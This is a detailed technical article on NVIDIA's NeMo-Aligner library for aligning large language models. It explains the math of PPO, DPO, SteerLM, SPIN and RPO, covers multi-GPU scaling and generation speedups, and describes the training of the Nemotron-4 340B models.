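# NeMo-Aligner: NVIDIA's toolkit for RLHF, DPO and SteerLM training at large scale

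## What NeMo-Aligner is and the training methods it supports

NeMo-Aligner is an open-source library from NVIDIA for aligning large language models, which means training them further to give the kind of answers people prefer. NVIDIA released it in December 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change the code, and Gerald Shen and twelve co-authors described it in a 2024 paper. It extends NeMo, NVIDIA's general toolkit for building AI models, and relies on Megatron-LM, the company's library for training very large language models. According to its project page, active maintenance stopped in May 2025, and the code became a read-only archive that November.

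Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the remedy, developed at OpenAI, that NeMo-Aligner's central pipeline followed. Developers show the model good answers, use people's comparisons to learn which answers they like, and then train the model towards those. People preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained this way to those of the plain GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

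NVIDIA's *NeMo-Aligner* included this recipe, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and several later methods that drop some of its parts. The later methods described below are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), SteerLM and Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN). By early 2025 the toolkit's documentation also covered simpler reinforcement learning with REINFORCE, rejection sampling, Anthropic's Constitutional AI and a method for image generators.

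### Supervised fine-tuning and the reward model

Nearly every training method in the toolkit starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given responses to prompts. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the loss (the number that training reduces) is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the response. That probability is a product over the response's tokens, so the loss is a sum with one term per token.

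SFT has an obvious limit, in that somebody has to write the good answer first. It is often easier for people to look at two answers and pick the better one. A reward model turns such picks into a score. OpenAI built its reward model from the SFT model by replacing the last layer, which normally outputs probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, the loss is

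$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ is the probability that a person prefers the chosen response. If the two scores are equal, that probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and a reward of, say, 3.1 means little by itself.

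In the toolkit's data format, as shown in NVIDIA's tutorial *Model Alignment by RLHF*, each pair of responses took up two consecutive lines of a file, with the better one first (6 × 10 = 60 above 6 × 10 = 90), and the order was the only label. The tutorial's sample run, on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, produced a reward model that picked the preferred response in 69.57% of validation pairs. That is close to the 72.6% rate at which the labellers hired by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another, though the comparison is rough because the datasets differ. A reward model is still clearly noisy, so the next stage has to limit how far training relies on its scores.

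### RLHF with PPO

A reward model makes it possible to train a language model on responses that no person has written or read. The language model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. NeMo-Aligner did this with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which involved four models.

| Model | Starts as | Output | Learns during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
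| Actor (policy) | the SFT model | the response, token by token | yes |
| Reference policy | the same SFT model | the probability it gives each token of the actor's response | no |
| Reward model | the trained reward model | one score for the whole response | no |
| Critic | a copy of the reward model | at each token, an estimate of the reward still to come | yes |

A training step opens with the rollout. The actor takes a batch of prompts and writes a response to each, and the reward model scores the finished responses. The reference policy then processes the same text, which shows how far the actor has moved from its starting point. The quantity that PPO maximises is the score minus a penalty for that movement:

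$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a response scores 1.5 and its log-probability is 10 higher under the actor than under the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value in NVIDIA's sample script, the penalty is 0.2, which leaves a reward of 1.3. This difference in log-probability, averaged over the actor's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is why $\beta$ was called the KL penalty in the toolkit's settings.

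The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the actor will eventually find responses that score well but that no person would like, or it will repeat one high-scoring answer. Keeping the actor close to the SFT model limits both problems, but also limits how much the actor can improve. No formula gives the right $\beta$, so people find it by trial and error.

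A single score for a 300-token response doesn't show which tokens were responsible for it, so the critic estimates at every token how much reward is still to come. PPO makes tokens more likely when the outcome is better than that estimate and less likely when it is worse. The critic also trains on the observed rewards to improve its estimates. PPO limits how far each update can go. In NVIDIA's script, a token stopped contributing to the update once its probability had moved more than 20% from its value when the response was generated, in the direction the update favoured. The script collected 512 responses per step and trained on them in batches of 64, so the actor was updated eight times before it generated new responses.

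This setup is demanding because four models have to be in memory or quickly accessible, two of them train at once, and the actor must keep generating new text throughout training. PPO also had a reputation for instability, and NVIDIA's project page still listed the stability of the PPO phase under future work when the company archived the repository.

### DPO: preferences without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the policy which exactly maximises the penalised reward has a known form:

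$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But one can solve the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward-model loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward term cancels. What remains is the log-ratio, the logarithm of the actor's probability for a response divided by the reference policy's. With $\rho_{\text{chosen}}$ and $\rho_{\text{rejected}}$ for the log-ratios of the two responses, the DPO loss is

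$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_{\text{chosen}} - \rho_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

DPO uses the pairwise loss described earlier, but replaces the score with the log-ratio of the response's probability under the actor to its probability under the reference policy. Training requires the actor, the reference policy, and a fixed file of prompts with chosen and rejected responses. It doesn't require a critic or text generation.

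With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.69 because the actor and the reference policy are identical and both log-ratios are 0. After some training, the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 relative to the reference (it is about seven times as likely as before) and that of the rejected response has fallen by 3 (about a twentieth as likely). The margin is now $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$. The weight on the pair's gradient, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, has also fallen, from 0.5 to 0.38. This weighting makes pairs that the model already orders correctly count for less and pairs it gets wrong count for more. When Rafailov and colleagues removed it, the model could degenerate.

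The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so a chosen response that falls by 1 and a rejected one that falls by 6 give the same 0.47 as the more favorable case in the example. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for another library that offers DPO, notes that the gap typically widens because the rejected response becomes less likely, not because the chosen one becomes more likely. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to write the preferred answer. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by DPO, RPO, and IPO* similarly says that the share of pairs in the right order should rise during training, but warns that it does not correlate with final benchmark scores.

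Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. NeMo-Aligner was built to train far larger models. Plain DPO also treats slight and overwhelming preferences the same way. To address this, the toolkit supports Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), an NVIDIA variant of DPO in which each example includes a reward for both responses, so that training accounts for the size of the gap between them as well as its direction.

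### SteerLM: asking for the scores you want

RLHF and DPO both build one set of preferences into the model, which users can't change afterward. Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA raised this problem in *SteerLM* (2023) and proposed an alternative that uses only SFT. Every training example includes labels that describe how good the response is and in what ways.

The work begins with a model that predicts attributes. People rate responses for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and the model learns to predict the ratings. *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset paper from the same line of work, used a scale from 0 to 4 and combined its ratings with those of Open Assistant, a public collection of rated conversations, for nine attributes in all. The predictor next scores every response in the fine-tuning data, including responses that nobody has rated by hand. Finally the main model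 undergoes SFT on the labelled data, with the scores written as text between the prompt and the response. A request for a short and funny answer could carry this label string:

`quality:4,toxicity:0,humor:4,creativity:3,helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:1,verbosity:1`

Because the label comes before the response, the model learns what responses with those scores look like. This makes poor responses useful too. A rambling answer labelled as rambling teaches the model what the label means, whereas ordinary SFT would train the model to imitate it. After training, the user sets the scores. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, a request for a Shakespearean poem about NVIDIA, with creativity set to 0 and verbosity to 4, produced four conventional stanzas. The tutorial also lists a further round, in which the model writes responses to the highest-quality label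 and then trains on them, but omits it for simplicity.

SteerLM's weakness is that it trains the model on responses paired with labels but doesn't check whether the responses the model then writes earn the scores in their labels. *HelpSteer2* (2024) acknowledged this and described SteerLM 2.0, which NVIDIA also added to the toolkit. In SteerLM 2.0, the trained model writes several responses to a prompt and label, and a second round of training moves it towards the distribution of responses that the attribute predictor implies for that label. This brings back some of the sampling and scoring that the original method avoided.

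SteerLM's label format has remained in use longer than the toolkit, at least as a baseline. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a paper on controlling language models through their pretraining, compared its method against several baselines, including a 2.8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with SteerLM-style attribute lists.

### SPIN: training against the model's own answers

DPO needs pairs of responses that someone has compared. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) builds pairs from an ordinary SFT dataset without anyone comparing responses. The model answers each prompt in the dataset, and its answer is treated as rejected and the dataset's response as chosen. The model then trains on these pairs with a logistic loss very like DPO's, using its previous version as the reference. The process repeats with the updated model answering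 the prompts.

One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The response in the dataset includes a caveat that it has no current data and names buses as the traditional choice, whereas the model's answer is that 55% go by car, without qualification. Plain SFT would only make answers like the dataset's more likely, while SPIN also makes answers like the model's less likely. When Chen and colleagues continued SFT on data the model had already learned from, its scores stalled or fell.

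SPIN's training loop ends when the model's answers have the same distribution as those in the dataset, because the two can no longer be told apart. The SPIN paper proves that this is the only optimum of the method's objective. The quality of the dataset therefore limits SPIN. If the given responses are mediocre, SPIN trains the model to produce mediocre ones, while a reward model can in principle give a better answer a higher score than any in the dataset.

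The benefit of repeating the process is less clear. Chen and colleagues reported gains over successive rounds, but NVIDIA advised users in *Model Alignment by Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN)* to stop after one, having found that later rounds overfitted quickly. The company suggested this might be because its version, unlike the original, did not carry generated answers from one round into the next. Because of that difference, NVIDIA's results are not a clean test of the original method. The toolkit could also run SPIN on a base model without a prior SFT stage.

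### Why size is the difficulty

These methods take little code for a small model, but NeMo-Aligner was for models of 70 to 405 billion parameters, which do not fit on one GPU, the processor used for nearly all AI training. NVIDIA's tutorials mostly assumed GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810. Training needs far more memory because it also stores a gradient for each parameter (the direction in which to change it) and the optimiser's running averages. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter in total, or about 1.1 terabytes for the smaller model and 6.5 for the larger. PPO with four 70-billion-parameter models, two of them being trained, needs roughly 2.5 terabytes. That would fill 32 GPUs, not counting the memory needed to process text.

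So the model has to be split across GPUs, and Megatron-LM supplied the ways to split it. Tensor parallelism divides the matrices in each layer among several GPUs, which each compute part of the result and exchange it with the others. This exchange happens in every layer, so tensor parallelism works best among GPUs with very fast connections, usually the eight inside one node (a single server). Pipeline parallelism puts the early layers on one group of GPUs and the later ones on another. Data passes from group to group, which needs less communication but leaves some GPUs idle while the pipeline fills and empties. Data parallelism splits the batch of examples rather than the model. Each complete copy of the model, which may span many GPUs, processes its own share of the examples, and the copies then average their gradients so that they stay identical.

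The number of GPUs in a job is the product of its tensor, pipeline and data parallelism sizes. For the fine-tuning stage of SteerLM with Meta's Llama 2 70B, NVIDIA set tensor parallelism to 8 and pipeline parallelism to 2, so each copy of the model occupied 16 GPUs. The job ran on 32 nodes, or 256 GPUs, which held 16 copies, and each copy handled 8 of the 128 examples in a batch.

Users without 256 GPUs could use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. For a weight matrix $W$, it adds two thin matrices whose product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, and the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns and the inner dimension is 32, LoRA trains about 520,000 numbers instead of 67 million. In NVIDIA's test on Llama 2 70B, LoRA trained 89 million parameters out of 70 billion and cut the minimum for SteerLM from 32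 GPUs to 8. With DPO, LoRA also let NVIDIA's implementation keep one set of weights in memory instead of the two that full training needed. The actor is the reference policy plus the added matrices, so the software could switch between the two by turning LoRA on or off.

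## How it runs PPO across many GPUs, and the speeds NVIDIA measured

PPO uses its four models at different times, and at 70 billion parameters each one fills several GPUs, so NVIDIA had to choose which models would share hardware. Its earlier library, NeMo-RLHF, ran every model as a separate job, as NVIDIA's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. NeMo-Aligner merged the four jobs into two. The actor and the reference policy have the same architecture and differ only in their weights, so they shared one group of GPUs. The critic and the reward model shared another in the same way. Each group kept one model's weights on its GPUs and the other's in CPU memory, which is larger but slower, and swapped them when the other model had to run.

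The two groups communicated through servers built with PyTriton, an NVIDIA library that lets Python programs answer requests over a network. The actor's job controlled the run and sent requests to the critic's group over HTTP. The groups could be in different clusters.

### One step from start to finish

In each step, the actor first generated responses to a small batch of prompts. The actor's job sent the finished batch asynchronously to the critic's group, which computed the reward model's scores and the critic's estimates. The actor's job started on the next batch without waiting for these results and collected them later.

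When all the responses were finished, the actor's group computed the probability of every token under the actor, loaded the reference policy's weights, and computed the probabilities again for the KL penalty. It then collected the scores and estimates, sent the critic its training data, and trained the actor while the other group trained the critic.

NVIDIA gave a rule for dividing the nodes so that neither group held up the other. In terms of the time $T$ that each task takes, it reads:

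$$T_{\text{reward model scoring}} + T_{\text{critic scoring}} \approx T_{\text{actor generation}} + T_{\text{reference scoring}}$$

$$T_{\text{critic training}} \le T_{\text{actor training}} + T_{\text{preparing the actor to generate}}$$

Meeting the first condition means the scores arrive at about the time the actor's group needs them, and meeting the second means the critic finishes training before new responses reach it. In its tests, NVIDIA gave a 70-billion-parameter critic half as many nodes as the actor, and a 13-billion-parameter critic a quarter as many.

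The actor's group spent only 0.1 seconds per step waiting for the critic in the tests on 70-billion-parameter models. That is good evidence that the critic was not a bottleneck, but it doesn't show that the critic's GPUs were busy. In *HybridFlow*, a paper on a competing system, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) objected that every model except the actor sits idle during generation, wasting its GPUs. They also reproduced the two-group layout in their own software, which separates the effect of the layout from that of NeMo-Aligner's code. Putting all four models on the same GPUs was faster with models of 13 and 34 billion parameters on 16 to 64 GPUs. The two-group layout was the fastest on 96 GPUs, and for the larger models on 128 as well. So the layout was a reasonable choice for the large clusters NVIDIA had in mind, but a poor one for small clusters.

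### Why writing responses takes most of the time

A model writes a response one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, so a 350-token response takes 350 passes. Computing the probabilities of a finished response takes only one pass, because all the tokens are already known. Without optimisation, generation takes up to 90% of total training time, according to *add trt_llm support* (Shen, 2024), the notes to a code change that addressed this problem.

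Each pass also makes poor use of the GPU, which has to read all its weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, or 17.5 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs. The H100, which NVIDIA used in its tests, reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the weights takes about 5 milliseconds per token. Generating several responses at once helps, because each GPU can read its weights once per pass for all of them. Every pass also has to start many small GPU programs, called kernels, and the delays add up. NVIDIA's training code was fast at heavy arithmetic on many tokens at once, but it performed very poorly when reused for generation.

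A KV cache reduces the computation needed to generate a response. In each layer, the model compares the newest token with every earlier one using two vectors per token, a key and a value. Those vectors don't change as the response grows, so the software can store them. Without the cache, every pass reprocesses the prompt and the response so far. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens and a response of the same length, that means processing about 1.57 million tokens instead of about 2,000. The time saved is proportionally smaller, because a GPU can process known tokens in parallel. Sheng and colleagues found that version 0.2.0 of NeMo-Aligner had no KV cache and that generation took up to 81.2% of the time in a step.

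Better software has reduced the generation bottleneck but not removed it. When NVIDIA timed Llama 3.3 70B in NeMo RL, the library that replaced NeMo-Aligner, generation took 287 of the 445 seconds in a step. In *TAILROLL*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that the rollout took 50% to 76% of step time in another current system.

### Making generation faster

In May 2024 NVIDIA released a beta version that used TensorRT-LLM, its software for fast text generation, to generate responses. At the start of a run, TensorRT-LLM compiled the actor into an engine, a form of the model with kernels designed for generation. The compiler also merged neighbouring operations so each pass launched fewer kernels, and the engine ran with a KV cache. Training stayed in the existing code, so the engine held a second copy of the actor's weights. Users could unload the engine during training to free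 memory, but NVIDIA's RLHF tutorial advised against this because reloading it slowed every step. Shen suggested generating fewer responses at once instead.

Before generating responses, NeMo-Aligner resharded the model so that it was split by tensor parallelism alone. Pipeline parallelism suits training, where many examples can follow one another through the stages. In generation, a token has to pass through every stage before work on the next token can start, so stages are idle unless other responses fill the gaps. For example, a model might occupy 16 GPUs in training, with each layer split eight ways and the layers divided into two pipeline stages. After resharding, the same GPUs would hold two complete copies, eight GPUs to a copy, and each copy would generate half the responses. Each GPU would then hold twice as many weights, which fit in memory because generation needs no gradients or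 optimiser averages.

An even smaller split might have been faster. Sheng and colleagues tested this in their own system on 16 GPUs, where training split each layer eight ways. A two-way split during generation cut generation time by 60.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and a four-way split cut it by 36.4% for a 13-billion-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter model leaves less room to reduce the split, since its weights alone would nearly fill two 80-gigabyte GPUs.

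After every training stage, the engine's weights are out of date and must be updated before the actor can generate again. Recompiling the engine would be slow, so NVIDIA used the TensorRT Refitter to write the new weights into the existing engine.

NeMo-Aligner also used a worker pool to handle responses of uneven length. If the software divides the prompts equally in advance, a copy of the actor that writes short responses finishes early and sits idle. In the pool, a small server handed out more prompts whenever a copy was free. Gholipour and colleagues' measurements suggest a limit to this approach. In their tests, the longest single response set the rollout's minimum duration, and a dispatcher that knew every length in advance finished within 0.2% of the ordinary one's time. They moved half-written responses between engines and stopped some of the longest ones early. Their models had 14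 and 32 billion parameters and ran on Huawei's chips, so the percentages may not carry over to NeMo-Aligner. Still, no pool of this kind can shorten a response that one copy is already writing.

### What each remedy was worth

NVIDIA timed the system on its own H100 nodes. The figures in its paper are means over five steps, excluding the first step of each run, when TensorRT-LLM compiled the engine. NVIDIA didn't run a rival system in these tests, so they only show how NeMo-Aligner's speed changes when a part is switched off or the number of nodes changes.

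NVIDIA removed the parts one at a time to measure how much each contributed. The actor and critic were both Llama 3 70B, with the actor on 8 nodes and the critic on 4. Each step used 128 responses.

| Set-up | Seconds per step | Relative to the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53.7 | 1 |
| Without TensorRT-LLM | 372.2 | 6.93 |
| Without resharding | 207.6 | 3.87 |
| Without refitting | 169.0 | 3.15 |
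| Without asynchronous requests | 82.8 | 1.54 |

The worker pool gave no meaningful gain because, with only 128 responses to share out, balancing the work added more time than the imbalance did. NVIDIA expected the pool to help with larger batches.

These factors can't be multiplied together, because resharding and refitting are part of how the toolkit used TensorRT-LLM. By the table's figures, TensorRT-LLM would have been only 2.2 times as fast as the generator it replaced (169.0 seconds against 372.2) if the toolkit had recompiled the engine at every step instead of refitting it, and only 1.8 times as fast without resharding.

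NVIDIA measured the 6.93 times speedup against NeMo's own text generator and didn't test another fast engine, such as the open-source vLLM. If the old generator still had no KV cache, as in version 0.2.0, some of the gain came from adding one. Other NVIDIA figures are similar. NVIDIA had announced a speedup of up to 5.6 times for Llama 2 70B before the January 2024 release of its NeMo framework, and Shen reported 6.96 times. At a conference that September, Shen and Zhang (2024) reported a speedup of close to 7 times and credited it to communication and training kernels as well as TensorRT-LLM. All these figures come from NVIDIA's own engineers, so they are not independent confirmation.

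The ratios also depend on the batch size. With 128 responses per step, skipping the refit added about 115 seconds, presumably to recompile the engine, and made the step about three times as long. On the same number of nodes, a step with 1,024 responses took 366.7 seconds, so the same delay would make it about 30% longer. The smaller batch was still realistic, since NVIDIA used that size to train its released Llama 3 70B PPO model.

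### Scaling to 768 GPUs

NVIDIA's main scaling test, described in the RLHF tutorial, kept Llama 3 70B as both actor and reward model, raised the batch to 1,024 responses and added nodes. Efficiency here is the speedup divided by the increase in hardware.

| Actor + critic nodes | GPUs | Seconds per step | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 4 | 96 | 366.7 | 1 | 100% |
| 16 + 8 | 192 | 190.4 | 1.93 | 96% |
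| 32 + 16 | 384 | 108.0 | 3.40 | 85% |
| 64 + 32 | 768 | 56.9 | 6.44 | 81% |

Quadrupling the hardware from 16 + 8 to 64 + 32 nodes gave a speedup of 3.35, an efficiency of 84%. The largest run spread the optimiser's data over more GPUs, which left enough free memory for each copy of the actor to generate 16 responses at a time instead of 8. That probably explains why the last doubling of hardware gave a better speedup (1.90) than the one before it (1.76).

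Part of the loss comes from the idle time while the training pipeline fills and drains, which recurs at every update because the optimiser has to wait until the pipeline is empty. With $p$ stages and $m$ micro-batches (the small groups of examples that follow one another through the stages), the idle share of the time is

$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}.$$

Suppose a copy of the actor spans 32 GPUs in four pipeline stages and processes one example at a time. Each update used 128 examples. On 16 actor nodes, there are four copies with 32 examples each, and the GPUs are idle for 3/35 of the time, or 9%. On 64 nodes, there are sixteen copies with only 8 examples each, and the GPUs are idle for 3/11 of the time, or 27%.

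Filling and draining can't be the whole explanation, because training is a small part of the step. NVIDIA published a breakdown of the step for another test, which used Llama 2 70B as actor and critic. The table below compares it with the company's largest run. The parts don't quite add up to the whole step because of rounding and omitted minor tasks.

| Seconds per step | Llama 2 70B, 32 + 16 nodes | Llama 2 70B, 64 + 32 nodes | Llama 3.1 405B, 84 + 42 nodes |
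|---|---|---|---|
| Whole step | 147.0 | 90.1 | 164.6 |
| Generating responses | 95.8 | 51.9 | 140.1 |
| Computing token probabilities | 14.8 | 8.1 | 17.2 |
| Refitting the engine | 12.3 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Waiting for the critic | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Training | 21.2 | 15.1 | 5.6 |
| *Responses per step* | *1,024* | *1,024* | *128* |

Doubling the hardware cut the Llama 2 step from 147.0 seconds to 90.1, which is 16.6 seconds more than the ideal 73.5. Refitting accounts for 5.6 of those seconds, training for 4.5 and generation for 4.0. Refitting took about 12 seconds regardless of the number of nodes, because most of that time was spent reloading the engine. In the tutorial's tests NVIDIA left the engine on the GPUs, which may be one reason those tests scaled better. The comparison is rough, because step times at 32 + 16 nodes had a standard deviation of 26.7 seconds and each mean covers five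 steps, so the measured speedup of 1.63 could easily be off by 0.2.

The speedup depends as much on batch size as on the software. With 512 responses per step and a 13-billion-parameter critic, going from 8 + 2 to 32 + 8 nodes made the Llama 2 70B actor's steps only 2.68 times as fast, an efficiency of 67%. NVIDIA raised the batch to 1,024 to give the larger clusters enough work. But a larger batch also changes the training itself, and NVIDIA used only 128 responses per step for the Llama 3 model it released. Training with a batch that small is unlikely to reach 84% efficiency on 768 GPUs.

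Because PPO training doesn't scale perfectly, running it on more GPUs uses more total GPU time. For the May 2024 beta, Shen estimated that PPO on Anthropic's public comparison data would take 11.1 hours on 128 GPUs or 3.5 hours on 512. The 512-GPU run would use about a quarter more GPU-hours.

### Llama 3.1 405B

NVIDIA's largest test used Llama 3.1 405B as actor and critic, on 1,008 H100s. Generation took 140.1 of the 164.6 seconds in each step. The model's 810 gigabytes of weights don't fit into the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory in one node, so NVIDIA turned resharding off and the actor had to generate through a pipeline. Its responses were also longer, averaging 916 tokens compared with 351 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

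The 405B run was slower than its response length and model size can fully explain. Over the whole step, it produced about 0.7 tokens per second per GPU, while Llama 3 70B on 768 GPUs produced 7.8, an elevenfold gap for a model less than six times as large. Much of the remaining slowdown probably came from pipelined generation and the small batch of 128 responses, which gave each copy of the actor few responses to generate in parallel. The test showed that the toolkit could run PPO on the largest open model of July 2024, though far less efficiently than on a 70-billion-parameter one. NVIDIA left faster pipelined generation for future work.

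## Models trained with it, from test runs to Nemotron

NVIDIA's speed tests timed only a few steps each, so they reveal little about the quality of the resulting models. The evidence on quality comes from complete training runs, which range from short tests of each method to the runs that produced NVIDIA's released Nemotron models. These runs show that the toolkit worked on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Its effect on the models' scores can't be separated from the effects of the base model, the data and the algorithm, because no two runs differ only in the library.

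### Tests of the individual methods

NVIDIA scored its test models on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. A version of GPT-4 grades the 160 answers from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the mean grade.

| Method | Base model | Score | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Llama 3 70B | 8.13 | 7.96, the same model before PPO | +0.17 |
| DPO | Mistral 7B | 7.60 | 7.34, the published Zephyr model | +0.26 |
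| SteerLM with LoRA | Llama 2 70B | 7.43 | 7.54, SteerLM with full training | −0.11 |
| SPIN | Mistral 7B | 7.04 | 6.64, Zephyr after SFT only | +0.40 |

NVIDIA attributed the gap of 0.11 between LoRA and full training to noise in the benchmark, which is plausible. If the grades have a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, the mean of 160 grades has a standard error of 0.16. So LoRA used fewer GPUs with little or no loss in quality, and it processed five times as many examples per second per GPU.

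The PPO gain of 0.17 is hardly larger, and the way NVIDIA chose the final model probably inflated it. *HelpSteer2*, which describes the same recipe, reports that the company ran 64 steps, tested the model every four steps, and used MT-Bench to help choose which version to keep. The best of 16 noisy scores is usually higher than the score the same model would get if tested again. Other benchmarks suggest no general improvement. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, the score rose from 39.6 to 39.9, with a margin of error of about 2 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the score fell from 0.60 to 0.56. NVIDIA suspected this was because the PPO prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of that test.

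The DPO test is more convincing. It followed the published recipe for Zephyr, a chat model made from Mistral 7B by SFT and then DPO. NVIDIA's version scored 6.77 after SFT and 7.60 after DPO, a rise of 0.83 that is far outside the noise. Its lead of 0.26 over the published model may not be real, but the software test only needed to match that model's score. The SPIN run started from the same base model and used a quarter of the SFT data. NVIDIA compared the SPIN score with the published SFT score of 6.64, although its own SFT run had reached 6.77. Using 6.77 as the baseline cuts the gain from 0.40 to 0.27.

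In *HelpSteer2*, the SFT data made a bigger difference than the choice of method. Llama 3 70B scored 6.75 after SFT on Open Assistant and 7.96 after SFT on Daring Anteater, a set of 100,000 mostly synthetic conversations, a difference of 1.21 points. With Daring Anteater as the SFT data, DPO raised the score to 8.09, PPO to 8.13 and SteerLM 2.0 to 8.28, a gain of at most 0.32.

### A reward model with five outputs

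In June 2024 NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B as a base model, a reward model and an instruct model, which is trained to follow instructions. *HelpSteer2* reports that NVIDIA fine-tuned its Nemotron-4 models with NeMo-Aligner. NVIDIA needed the reward model early to select much of the instruct model's training data.

NVIDIA trained the reward model on the HelpSteer2 dataset, which has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. About 86% of the responses came from NVIDIA's own models. At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At first, raters agreed poorly on helpfulness, at 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. NVIDIA clarified its guidelines, kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped prompts where raters still disagreed, which raised agreement to 0.79. NVIDIA and its contractor discarded about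 half the ratings in all.

NVIDIA didn't use a pairwise reward model, whose scores have no fixed scale. It trained a regression reward model, which predicts the ratings themselves and so produces five numbers instead of one. With $a_k$ for people's rating on attribute $k$ and $\hat a_k$ for the prediction, the loss is the mean squared error:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(\hat a_k - a_k)^2.$$

PPO and similar methods need a single reward, so NVIDIA took a weighted sum of the predicted ratings. For a smaller reward model built on Llama 3 70B, the weights were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence. A response with predicted ratings of 3, 4 and 4 would score 6.95. Complexity and verbosity had zero weight, but NVIDIA argued that predicting them separately made the model less likely to rate an answer highly just because it was long. The fixed scale also let the company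 discard any conversation below a chosen score, regardless of its prompt.

The 340B reward model scored 92.0%, the highest score at the time, on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The quality of the ratings mattered. Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% when NVIDIA trained it on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% when NVIDIA trained it on the original HelpSteer.

The regression method seems to have mattered less. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added pairwise preferences for the same prompts and responses, which allowed a fair comparison between regression and pairwise training. The best regression model scored 93.0%, and the best pairwise model trained from scratch scored 92.7%. Training on the ratings first and the preferences second gave 93.7%, so the two kinds of data were partly complementary.

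### Nemotron-4 340B: SFT, DPO and RPO

NVIDIA trained the instruct model in six stages, described in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). More than 98% of the training data was synthetic, and people supplied only about 20,000 examples, including HelpSteer2. The first SFT stage trained only on code, using 800,000 examples, because NVIDIA had found that learning many tasks at once could cause conflicts between them. The second used 200,000 varied examples, including a little code to limit forgetting.

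NVIDIA then ran DPO on 160,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses. It found that the chosen responses became less likely along with the rejected ones, even when the chosen ones were good. Long training also tended to raise one benchmark score while lowering others. To counter this, NVIDIA added a small SFT loss on the chosen responses. It then ran three rounds of RPO.

Whereas DPO always rewards a larger margin between the two responses, RPO gives the margin a target. Let $m$ be the DPO margin, $\beta(\rho_{\text{chosen}} - \rho_{\text{rejected}})$, and let $g$ be the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, multiplied by a scaling factor $\eta$ that NVIDIA set to 1. The loss is

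$$\sigma(g)\log\frac{\sigma(g)}{\sigma(m)} + (1-\sigma(g))\log\frac{1-\sigma(g)}{1-\sigma(m)}.$$

This is the KL divergence between two estimates of the probability that the chosen response is better, $\sigma(g)$ from the reward model and $\sigma(m)$ from the actor. Its derivative with respect to the margin $m$ is $\sigma(m) - \sigma(g)$, which is zero when the margin equals the reward gap $g$.

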